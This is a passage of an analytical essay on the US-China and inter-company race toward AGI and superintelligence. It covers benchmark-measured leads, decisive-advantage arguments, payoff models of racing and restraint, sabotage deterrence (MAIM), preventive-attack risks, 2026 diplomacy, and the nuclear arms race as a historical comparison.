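Rivals can also steal the weights of a hidden system. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 and doubt that any quick fix could raise them to level 4 or 5 within a few months. However, a theft closes only the gap that existed on the day it happened, and the thief still needs the skill to improve the model and enough chips to run it at scale.

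The same paper argues that the world was not yet in a race to AGI in 2025, partly because staff still moved between leading laboratories and countries and because many strong models were open to all. Both would be unlikely in a real race. If that's right, the things that keep leads short now would weaken as the race became more serious. Leaders would publish less, restrict access to their models and make it harder for staff to leave, and their rivals would rely more on theft to catch up.

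### How large the leads are

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the top position and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Companies overtake each other less often than this suggests, because the count records a new leader whenever a model beats the top score, even if the same company made both models. In 2025 OpenAI's o3-pro led for 58 days and its GPT-5 for another 61, until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro scored half a point more. By these scores, OpenAI stayed first from June until Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed it in November. But the margins are thin, and each score is uncertain by several points. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came within 0.3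 points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than seven weeks old.

Epoch AI also measures how far the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best models of any kind. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the top open model and found the last date on which the overall leader was not clearly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to outscore the earlier leader. Both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and leading laboratories don't always release their most capable systems.

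The order of the two leading countries has been more stable. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index came from the United States. For each day, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the leading US model was no more than one point ahead of that day's best Chinese model. This gap averaged 7 months and ranged from 4 to 14. Applying the same method to Epoch's mid-2026 scores gives a gap of a little over 5 months when Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max in May.

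On this evidence, the early-peak view fits a contest between states better than one between companies, because the leading country has been easier to predict than the leading company. But we can't use this record to estimate how persistent a lead would be in the two-stage example, because the example assumes equal efforts and China has had to compete under American restrictions on chips.

Other estimates of the gap differ. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including two that it had reason to think no developer had trained on. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier, roughly level with GPT-5. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as good as US models that were two months old. CAISI's estimate is more credible because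 it committed to its tests in advance. DeepSeek acknowledged a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. CAISI's chart shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis that shows it roughly constant. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading open-weight models had moved closer to the frontier on cyber tasks. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the institute estimated that they lagged by six to ten months for most of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026.

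Some of the disagreement comes from measuring the lead in different units. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index described the gap between the US and China as "effectively closed", with the best US model 2.7 percent ahead, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. But a gap of a few percent can represent months of progress. Open-weight models trail the leaders on Epoch's index by an average of eight points, or about 5 percent of the top score. In 2025 and 2026, the leaders took about six months to gain that many points.

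### Why current leads may not predict later ones

All these figures come from a period when people did most of the research and laboratories sold access to most of their best models, and either condition could change. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may already be widening because US companies use AI to build their next models. That alone would not widen the gap, since Chinese developers also report that their models speed up research (The Decoder). Restrictions on imitation could matter more. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) described a possible lag of up to nine months as China faced export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

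A lag of the same length would also be a larger share of the push to superintelligence, because that stage would be shorter. In an earlier model by Forethought's Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems follow within another year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. A seven-month lag would be about a fifth of the first period and more than half of the second.

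### Kokotajlo on slow take-offs

Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a project could gain a decisive advantage even if take-off lasts for years. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and gave at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could take over the world if it chose to.

He starts with military history, claiming that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Germany in 1939, for example, would have been the favourite against all the armies of 1910. No state ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries. But if progress were 10 times faster, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and if it were 100 times faster, a lead of about four months would be enough.

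Kokotajlo explains how one project could build such a lead without discovering more than everyone else combined. Suppose a leader makes 12 discoveries a year and nine rivals make 10 each. If the rivals publish everything and the leader publishes nothing, the leader can use 102 discoveries a year and each rival only 90. The leader pulls further ahead by keeping secrets, even though the rivals together make more than seven times as many discoveries. He expects secrets to last, because people and institutions would leak at about the same rate as now while research sped up. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

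The rivals in this example could stop publishing and share their discoveries only with each other. They would then have 90 discoveries a year, while the leader would have only its own 12. Kokotajlo replies that such coalitions would be hard to run, because AI progress depends on rare, talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be the new leading project. His point about face-to-face work is weaker if AI systems do the research, since members could then exchange results and whole models as files.

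His figures are also less favourable than he thought. He equates the six months that remain of a leader's one-year lead with 15 to 150 years of progress in the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months equals 5 to 50 years. By his standard of 30 years, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast. A seven-month lead, the average gap between the United States and China, would be enough at about 51 times, and a seven-week lead would not be enough even at 100 times.

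Kokotajlo later advised against including the post in a review of the best writing of 2019. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he calls one of its key arguments "importantly flawed" and offers an improved version. The original post still shows that a leader doesn't need to invent more than the rest of the world combined, but its 30 percent figure should carry little weight.

### Obstacles to dominance

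The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that people who want to race to AGI overestimate the chance of a decisive advantage. Racers tend to imagine a threshold at which an AI lets its owner dominate anyone with a weaker one. The philosophers think it at least as plausible that dominance would require a wide gap in capability. If capability rose in numbered levels, a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone would get that far ahead.

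Nuclear deterrence makes a state hard to dominate, however far behind it is in AI, as long as it can still destroy its enemy's cities. To overcome this, the leader would need new weapons or far better planning, and probably a large and sudden lead. The main reply is that AI could provide these advantages. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, lists advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyber weapons among the possible routes to military dominance. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree, warning elsewhere in their paper that AI could locate missile submarines or disable the systems that command nuclear forces. Such methods would weaken deterrence, but a state would need great confidence in them before acting, since a few surviving missiles could still be catastrophic.

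Military strength depends on large numbers of weapons, and a better AI can't produce drones without factories. If building an arsenal took three years and a rival began seven months after the leader, the leader would have only a seven-month head start in production. Armed forces can also be slow to adopt software. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that the US military can take more than a year to certify a supplier and its model, which is longer than most estimates of the American lead. Production limits matter less for cyber weapons, which need no factories, and they would matter less for hardware too if AI sped up robotics and construction.

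As long as well-resourced states can steal model weights, nobody can be sure of keeping a large lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might help developers fix their security gaps. A leader has a strong incentive to try this, and if it succeeds before the fastest period of progress, rivals will no longer be able to catch up by stealing weights when it matters most. Even a rival that did steal the weights would probably fall behind again if it had few chips.

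Rivals might hold a leader back by threatening to sabotage its data centres or strike them with missiles, but only if they can see its progress in time. Their success also depends on which attacks are possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars between states with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have had much effect, so an attacker might have to use missiles. If so, and if the leader has nuclear weapons, deterrence protects its data centres as well as its rival's independence.

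An intelligence explosion might override all these obstacles by creating a huge lead in months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such fast progress also makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state has the advantage. This is a good reason to value winning less, but it doesn't make the lead any smaller, and a government confident in its own control would still race for it.

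Together, the obstacles make dominance unlikely for a state with a lead of a few months, unless progress becomes dozens of times faster or a cyber weapon proves decisive. They are much less likely to prevent dominance by a state with a lead of several years.

A lower chance of dominance doesn't necessarily make restraint the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with a payoff table, and intend only the order of the numbers to matter. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, its restrained rival gets 0 and the racing state originally gets 4, which they reduce to 3 to reflect their doubts about dominance. Racing is still never worse than restraint in the revised table, because it gives the same result against a restrained rival and a better one against a racing rival. They nevertheless conclude that racing is no longer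 the dominant strategy.

Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival would race with probability p if the state held back and with probability p′ if it raced. The state's expected payoff is 3 − 3p from restraint and 3 − 2p′ from racing, so restraint is better when

$$p < \tfrac{2}{3}\,p'$$

Suppose a rival is 90 percent likely to race if a state races. The state then does better by holding back only if doing so lowers that chance below 60 percent. With these payoffs, a state that is certain its rival will race regardless should race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case because they think such certainty is unrealistic.

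### How far ahead feels safe

Competitors respond to the lead they think exists, which may differ from the lead that tests show. In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, became the first Chinese model to top the coding leaderboard run by the testing platform Arena. NDTV reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, took the latest developments as evidence that the United States could not risk slowing AI down with excessive regulation. In the same month, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that Chinese advances were intensifying the pressure on American rivals. Yet most estimates that year put Chinese models several months behind. According to the investor-written State of AI Report, one leaderboard can matter so much because buyers, policymakers and journalists use such rankings to form a shared view of who leads.

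In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. Qian argues that the required lead depends more on how threatening China seems than on benchmarks. People mistake China's ambitions for achievements, or treat a few impressive examples as typical of the whole country. They also worry about advantages that benchmarks might miss.

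If Qian is right, a wider gap might not relieve the pressure. On the early-peak view, a leader relaxes once it is far enough ahead, but a government that never decides how far is enough has no point at which to relax. The follower's beliefs also matter. Chinese leaders have more reason to keep going if they think they are 3 percent behind than if they think they are eight months behind, even though both figures could describe the same models.

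The lowest published estimate of the gap in 2026 was two to three months, in The Cipher Brief, which gave no method. The highest was nine months, which Ahmed described as possible. A government that plans for the lowest estimate will think it can pause for only two months without losing its lead, even if its true lead is seven months.

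## What changes when governments join the race?

A government can reduce the number of competitors, for instance by merging its country's AI laboratories or holding them all to the same rules. It can also make the remaining competitors more hostile, because states have more to fear from each other than companies do. Whether the race becomes more or less intense depends on which effect is larger.

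### Fewer competitors, more hostility

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model puts both effects into one formula. When no team knows anyone's capability, each chooses the safety level

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

where n is the number of teams, e is enmity and µ is how widely capabilities vary. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ at 1, the formula gives:

| Competitors | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
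|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 0.4 | 50% |
| Two national projects | 1 | 50% |
| Two national projects | 0.7 | 29% |
| Three companies | 0.4 | 17% |
| Five companies backed by hostile governments | 1 | 80% |

The danger depends only on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If governments turn five companies into two projects, enmity can rise to two and a half times its old level before the danger increases. If there were only three serious companies at the start, the same two hostile projects would raise the chance of disaster from 17 to 50 percent. The danger is greatest in the last row, where governments bring their hostility to the race but leave all the companies competing.

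The formula assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every rival, which is unrealistic. Suppose two countries have two companies each, and enmity is 0.1 towards the other company at home and 1 towards each company abroad. Average enmity is then 0.7, and the chance of disaster is 64 percent. Merging the companies within each country lowers that chance to 50 percent, even though each project's only remaining rival is the foreign one, towards which its enmity is 1. Merging therefore helps most if the companies already see the race as a national one.

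Governments also have intelligence services, which may tell each side how capable the other is. In the model, the five companies in the first row and the two national projects in the second have the same chance of disaster only when no one knows how capable any side is. With full public knowledge, the chance is 60 percent for the companies and 67 percent for the national projects.

### The threat of sabotage

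A state can also attack a project it can't outrun. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that this threat could hold the race back. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that a state whose rival is close to superintelligence has a reason to stop the project, because the rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its AI, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. The paper also argues that sabotage is easier than protection. Spies can bribe or blackmail staff to tamper with training data, and hackers can quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. If that fails, the state can openly attack a data centre's power and cooling systems, and then use missiles. Burying a data centre would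 make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff.

A state that seeks dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project before it is nearly finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

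They tie the threat to fully autonomous AI research, the step that matters most to a state worried about a rival's dominance. They consider the arrival of AGI too vague a threshold. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if bottlenecks cut the overall gain to a factor of ten, a decade of progress would take a year. A rival might tolerate AI that transforms ordinary business but threaten a project about to automate its own research. On this argument, the confrontation comes after the first transformative AI, unless that AI is itself an automated researcher.

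The timing also depends on how fast the last stage is. Suppose a state needs two months to discover that a rival has automated its research and three more to sabotage the project. If superintelligence arrives a year after the research is automated, the state can wait for proof, but if it arrives after only four months, the state has to start the sabotage before it has proof. A state that expects a very fast take-off therefore has to make its threats, and perhaps carry them out, around the first threshold.

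If deterrence worked, nobody would sprint for superintelligence, but states would still build up their ability to attack data centres. The race might then stop accelerating while states remained intensely hostile to each other. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They hope that prosperity and inspections will eventually allow several countries to jointly supervise a slow approach to superintelligence.

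### Why the threat might fail

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that threats of sabotage may become the default, but adds that they are stable only if each side can see enough of the other's work and can disrupt it. The precedents it cites include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. These cases show that states sabotage dangerous projects, but they are weaker evidence for mutual restraint because the sabotage was mainly one-sided.

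AI could also weaken the threat of sabotage as it improves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer deterrence to racing because mutual sabotage slows both sides down. But they warn that better surveillance and cyber defence may make covert sabotage impossible. That would leave only the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable. Their objection supports the view that hostility would peak late, because the milder options would disappear just as the stakes became highest.

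Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing an incentive rather than calling for attacks. To keep a crisis from spreading, they want states to agree on which actions lead to which responses, put large data centres far from cities and accept inspections. They say MAIM has the advantage of not needing lengthy treaty talks, but several of these measures would require agreements that rivals find hard to reach.

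Other strategists want to rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in a RAND newsletter, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare to withstand the transition to AGI, however it unfolds, rather than try to win the race or slow it. A government confident that it could survive coming second would have less reason to attack or to cut corners on safety.

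### What would make a leader strike first

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the conditions that make such an attack more or less likely in a race to AGI. According to a summary in the newsletter Import AI, they conclude that the race does make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI".

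An invented example shows why belief matters so much. A leader counts domination by a rival as a loss of 1,000 and a war as a loss of 800. A missile strike would halve the chance of domination but carry a 20 percent risk of war. Covert sabotage would cut that chance by only a tenth, with a 1 percent risk of war.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of domination | Net gain from covert sabotage | Net gain from a missile strike |
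|---|---|---|
| 5% | −3 | −135 |
| 10% | 2 | −110 |
| 20% | 12 | −60 |
| 40% | 32 | 40 |

Sabotage becomes worthwhile at 8 percent and a missile strike at 32 percent. A convincing demonstration, an alarming intelligence report or a persuasive adviser could move a leader from one row to the next, even if the rival's AI has not changed.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller also puts beliefs ahead of the actual rate of progress. He considers three ways to prevent an attack, and each has a weakness:

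- A state can protect its data centres and staff, but it pays for this in advance, and the precautions may slow its own research.
- It can threaten to retaliate, but an attacker that expects to stay hidden has little to fear. A state that is losing the race might also gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy a stronger one, so the threat has to go beyond a like-for-like response.
- It can reassure its rival with shared technology or openness, and might even leave its data centres vulnerable on purpose. But a state can't quickly change a threatening reputation, and racing hard makes that more difficult.

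Mueller notes that a leader might attack too, striking a rival to keep its monopoly on AGI. The danger of war may therefore continue after the first transformative AI, when both the leader and the follower would have reasons to attack.

China might not want to stop American research. Mueller suggests it could let the United States do the expensive pioneering, steal or copy the results, and then try to put them to better use. A country with this strategy would spy rather than attack, because an attack would cut off the supply of discoveries.

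In the same collection, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that winning the race would bring as large an advantage as leaders may fear. The main obstacle is again nuclear retaliation, because the winner could never fully test an operation to destroy every weapon at once. Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 independent targets, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The defender could also add decoys or hide weapons on the seabed. Fearon therefore sees less reason to take extreme measures to be first, and he worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups build biological weapons. If governments accepted his argument, the estimates in the table would fall, but a leader who did not accept it might still strike.

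States and companies could also work together to limit the competition. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe consider ordinary arms control unsuited to AI, because military and civilian systems look so alike that inspectors would have to see a state's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to large markets. RAND researcher Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that growing dangers shared by all could create conditions for cooperation.

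### What Washington and Beijing have done

The US and China began talking about AI before either government treated superintelligence as an emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) traces the talks to a meeting in California in 2023. When officials met in Switzerland the next year, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Even so, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

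The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. In July 2025 it published a national strategy called *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps points out that the plan also endorses open-source and open-weight models, which she thinks make progress easier for others to check. Such models also help rivals catch up, so the plan did not treat AI as a weapon that required the United States to keep every advance secret.

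The White House changed its approach in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that was very good at breaking into computer systems. The Los Angeles Times reported that alarm in Washington and Beijing led officials to discuss reviving plans for an emergency channel before Trump's visit to China in May. At the time, one Washington analyst saw almost no support among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

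Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, and the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The commitments are nearly identical, but the American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that either government expects AI to surpass people in nearly everything soon.

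The United States and China still had to work out much of how the channel would operate. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought they would probably use the channel if an AI agent in one country broke into computers in the other. Chris McGuire, a former US official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thought the United States was ahead, but China was close enough to believe it could catch up.

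On September 29 Trump also signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It has no legal force. If all six companies followed it, none would gain by dropping the agreed controls, but a company that expects the others to cheat still has the same reason to cut corners. On October 4, according to Gizmodo, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

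In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in command, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported on November 12 that the alert channel was not yet finished.

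A week later the two leaders attended the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let anyone stifle it, according to ABP Live's *APEC Summit*. Xi compared the APEC economies to passengers in the same boat. Amar Ujala's *APEC समिट*, a Hindi report, adds that Xi and other Asian leaders called for countries to share and regulate AI fairly, and that Washington had tightened limits on remote access to advanced chips earlier that week. The United States was therefore offering to talk about accidents while it worked to keep China behind.

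### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China's public position is that AI should benefit everyone and that an international body should help govern it. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that Xi promoted a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation at the previous year's summit and called AI a "public good". Chinese officials suggested basing the organisation in Shanghai. A state that is behind has obvious reasons to ask for shared technology and common rules, so China's position is weak evidence of what it would do if it were ahead.

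Its domestic plans are better evidence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 focuses on using AI in industry, science, public services and daily life. It aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These targets fit a country that expects to gain most from using AI widely, and they are consistent with Mueller's idea of a fast follower.

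RAND (2026) describes five contests between countries, and it separates the race to AGI from the race to adopt AI across the economy. A country could concentrate on adoption and still believe it was competing hard. If China is mainly competing on adoption, an American sprint to superintelligence would be a response to a rival that is trying to win a different race.

There is also contrary evidence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the company's ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. China has put large sums into its chip industry, including a $47.5 billion fund announced in 2024, and its diplomats repeatedly raise American chip restrictions. Those chips would be useful for either goal. A plan for adoption could also turn into a sprint fairly quickly, because the data centres that run AI for factories and hospitals can also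 be used for research.

The public record therefore suggests that Beijing puts adoption first, but it can't rule out a secret state project or a later change of plan. Neither possibility counts against the late-peak view that states will sprint only later.

### Where the idea of a race came from

AI companies have a commercial interest in the claim that China is racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh traced this claim almost entirely to sources linked to the United States. In March 2025, OpenAI urged the White House to protect developers from a patchwork of state laws and preserve their freedom to train on copyrighted material, arguing that both were necessary to stay ahead of China. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a wider camp that opposes mandatory safety testing and whose members argue that it would let China win. The researchers take the rivalry seriously but reject this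 argument.

The danger may be real even if some people exaggerate it for profit. In the formula, if talk of a Chinese threat, accurate or not, raises enmity among five companies from 0.4 to 0.6, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent. The talk may also become accurate if it pushes China into racing, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

Governments helped create the rivalry. The US government restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and had military reasons for doing so. In November 2024 a congressional commission on relations with China recommended a government programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Companies seem to have used an existing rivalry to argue against rules they disliked.

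### Has state involvement followed capability?

On the late-peak view, governments become more involved as AI becomes more powerful. The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. The administration had shown little interest in talks, but it reopened them within weeks of seeing Mythos, and by the autumn it had a dialogue, an accord and an official in charge. The channel's likely subject, AI agents that break into other people's systems, had also become a practical problem by then.

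But the 2022 chip controls came before any of these systems existed, so expectations of future power were enough to get governments involved. The 2024 agreement on nuclear command also came early. States were already acting on forecasts when more capable AI arrived, and its arrival sped up their involvement.

How governments have become involved is a harder problem for the late-peak view, under which their involvement should intensify the race. Most of the new measures of 2026 were attempts to contain accidents, with the tighter chip rules as the main exception. Neither government is known to have merged its leading laboratories, as both do in *AI 2027*, or to have threatened the other's data centres. Of the factors in the formula, the number of competitors has hardly changed, and enmity may have fallen slightly because a dialogue now lets each side explain an accident.

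## Did earlier races peak at the first breakthrough or later?

States have raced through two thresholds once before, with nuclear weapons. The first was the atomic bomb of 1945, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. The second was the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of light atoms. The first American hydrogen device, tested in 1952, was about 550 times as powerful as the first atomic test. The race to the Moon had one clear finish line, so it can show how competitors behave as they near the end of a race.

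### The Manhattan Project

American scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, this fear peaked in mid-1942. That June the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones were due. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what he knew. They did, but at about that time Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

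The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, had hardly begun to spend money in 1942. It spent $16 million that year and $111 million in August 1944 alone, its most expensive month. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. The spending figures are from the official history, as posted by a reader under Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013).

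By then American leaders were losing their fear of Germany. British intelligence had concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no progress. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of a mission to find German nuclear research, studied documents captured in Strasbourg and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to one. He later called this evidence irrefutable, according to the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, although at the time even he wanted confirmation.

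Joseph Rotblat, a physicist, was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos weapons laboratory because he no longer saw a reason for the work. Between December 1944 and July 1945, the Manhattan Project spent $485 million, more than a quarter of its total up to then. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had argued that he couldn't rule out a German bomb while any evidence for one remained unexplained, and he seems not to have fully ruled one out until Germany's defeat. The project's purpose had also changed, from deterring Germany to attacking Japan.

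Fear of a rival bomb peaked three years before the first atomic test, and spending peaked about a year before it. Spending peaked later because the project first had to build enormous plants, and it fell as construction ended. In mid-1944, managers were spending about $100 million a month without knowing whether one of the main uranium plants would ever work, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were still in a hurry in 1945, but mainly to have a bomb ready before the war ended.

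### From monopoly to the hydrogen bomb

The table covers the American effort from its wartime peak to the first hydrogen device. Spending figures from 1947 on are for fiscal years ending in June and come from Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, an official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Manhattan Project. The warhead numbers are estimates from Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*.

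| Year | Spending ($ millions) | Tests | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | 939 | 0 | 0 |
| 1945 | 610 | 1 | 6 |
| 1946 | 281 | 2 | 11 |
| 1947 | 318 | 0 | 32 |
| 1948 | 463 | 3 | 110 |
| 1949 | 632 | 0 | 235 |
| 1950 | 671 | 0 | 369 |
| 1951 | 954 | 16 | 640 |
| 1952 | 1,766 | 10 | 1,005 |

For four years only the United States had the bomb. At first it relaxed, which fits the early-peak view that a leader with a long lead will slow down. Spending in 1946 was less than a third of its 1944 level. According to the Nuclear Museum, work on the hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super", went slowly, partly because scientists could not work out how to study the fusion reaction in a laboratory.

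But spending doubled between 1947 and 1949, before the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. The American lead still looked safe, but hostility was growing. In 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. A long lead reduced the pressure only while relations with the rival were tolerable.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission then wrote to President Truman about a hydrogen bomb that could obliterate 100 square miles or more (Office of the Historian, *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*). At the end of October, the commission's scientific advisers, led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. Most of them wrote in the *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb* (1949) that the "extreme dangers to mankind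 inherent in the proposal wholly outweigh any military advantage". They accepted that the Soviet Union might build the weapon anyway, but thought America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were more worried about coming second. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, answered the opponents in a letter telling Truman that the crisis was impossible to exaggerate. The physicist Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that some advocates equated giving up the weapon with surrender or with becoming a second-class power. Truman announced on January 31, 1950, that work on the bomb would continue, and in March he secretly ordered an all-out effort, according to The New York Review of Books.

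The decision is the clearest case in the nuclear race of a government accepting danger because a rival might get ahead. York later judged that the advisers had been basically right. He also found that both countries had started high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. If so, Truman's order did not provoke the Soviet programme, and American restraint alone would probably not have prevented it.

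Despite the alarm, spending rose only 6 percent in the fiscal year that included the Soviet test and Truman's decision. It then rose 42 percent in 1951 and 85 percent in 1952, when about three-fifths of the money went into building plants. Consumer prices had risen by about half since 1944, so real spending in 1952 was roughly a quarter above the wartime peak. Contractors employed 135,967 people, also more than in 1944. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, caused some of this increase, but the accounts don't show how much.

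It is harder to say when interest in preventive war peaked. Truman's advisers considered attacking the Soviet Union and rejected the idea in NSC 68, a policy paper of April 1950. In September 1953, a month after the first Soviet thermonuclear test, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state about the growing cost of deterrence and suggested that the country might one day have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment. But a private memorandum is weak evidence of readiness to strike. Some Americans had also favoured an attack earlier, during the monopoly, when the Soviet Union could not have replied with nuclear weapons.

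Spending and acceptance of danger were therefore both higher in the race for the hydrogen bomb than in the race for the atomic bomb, and willingness to attack may have been too. In the two-stage example, the second stage is more intense when competitors discover the value of the final prize only after the first threshold. The nuclear race fits this fairly well, because the hydrogen bomb was a side project until 1949. But the nuclear race also intensified because the main rival changed from Germany to the Soviet Union, a former ally, and the example leaves this out.

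### The missile gap

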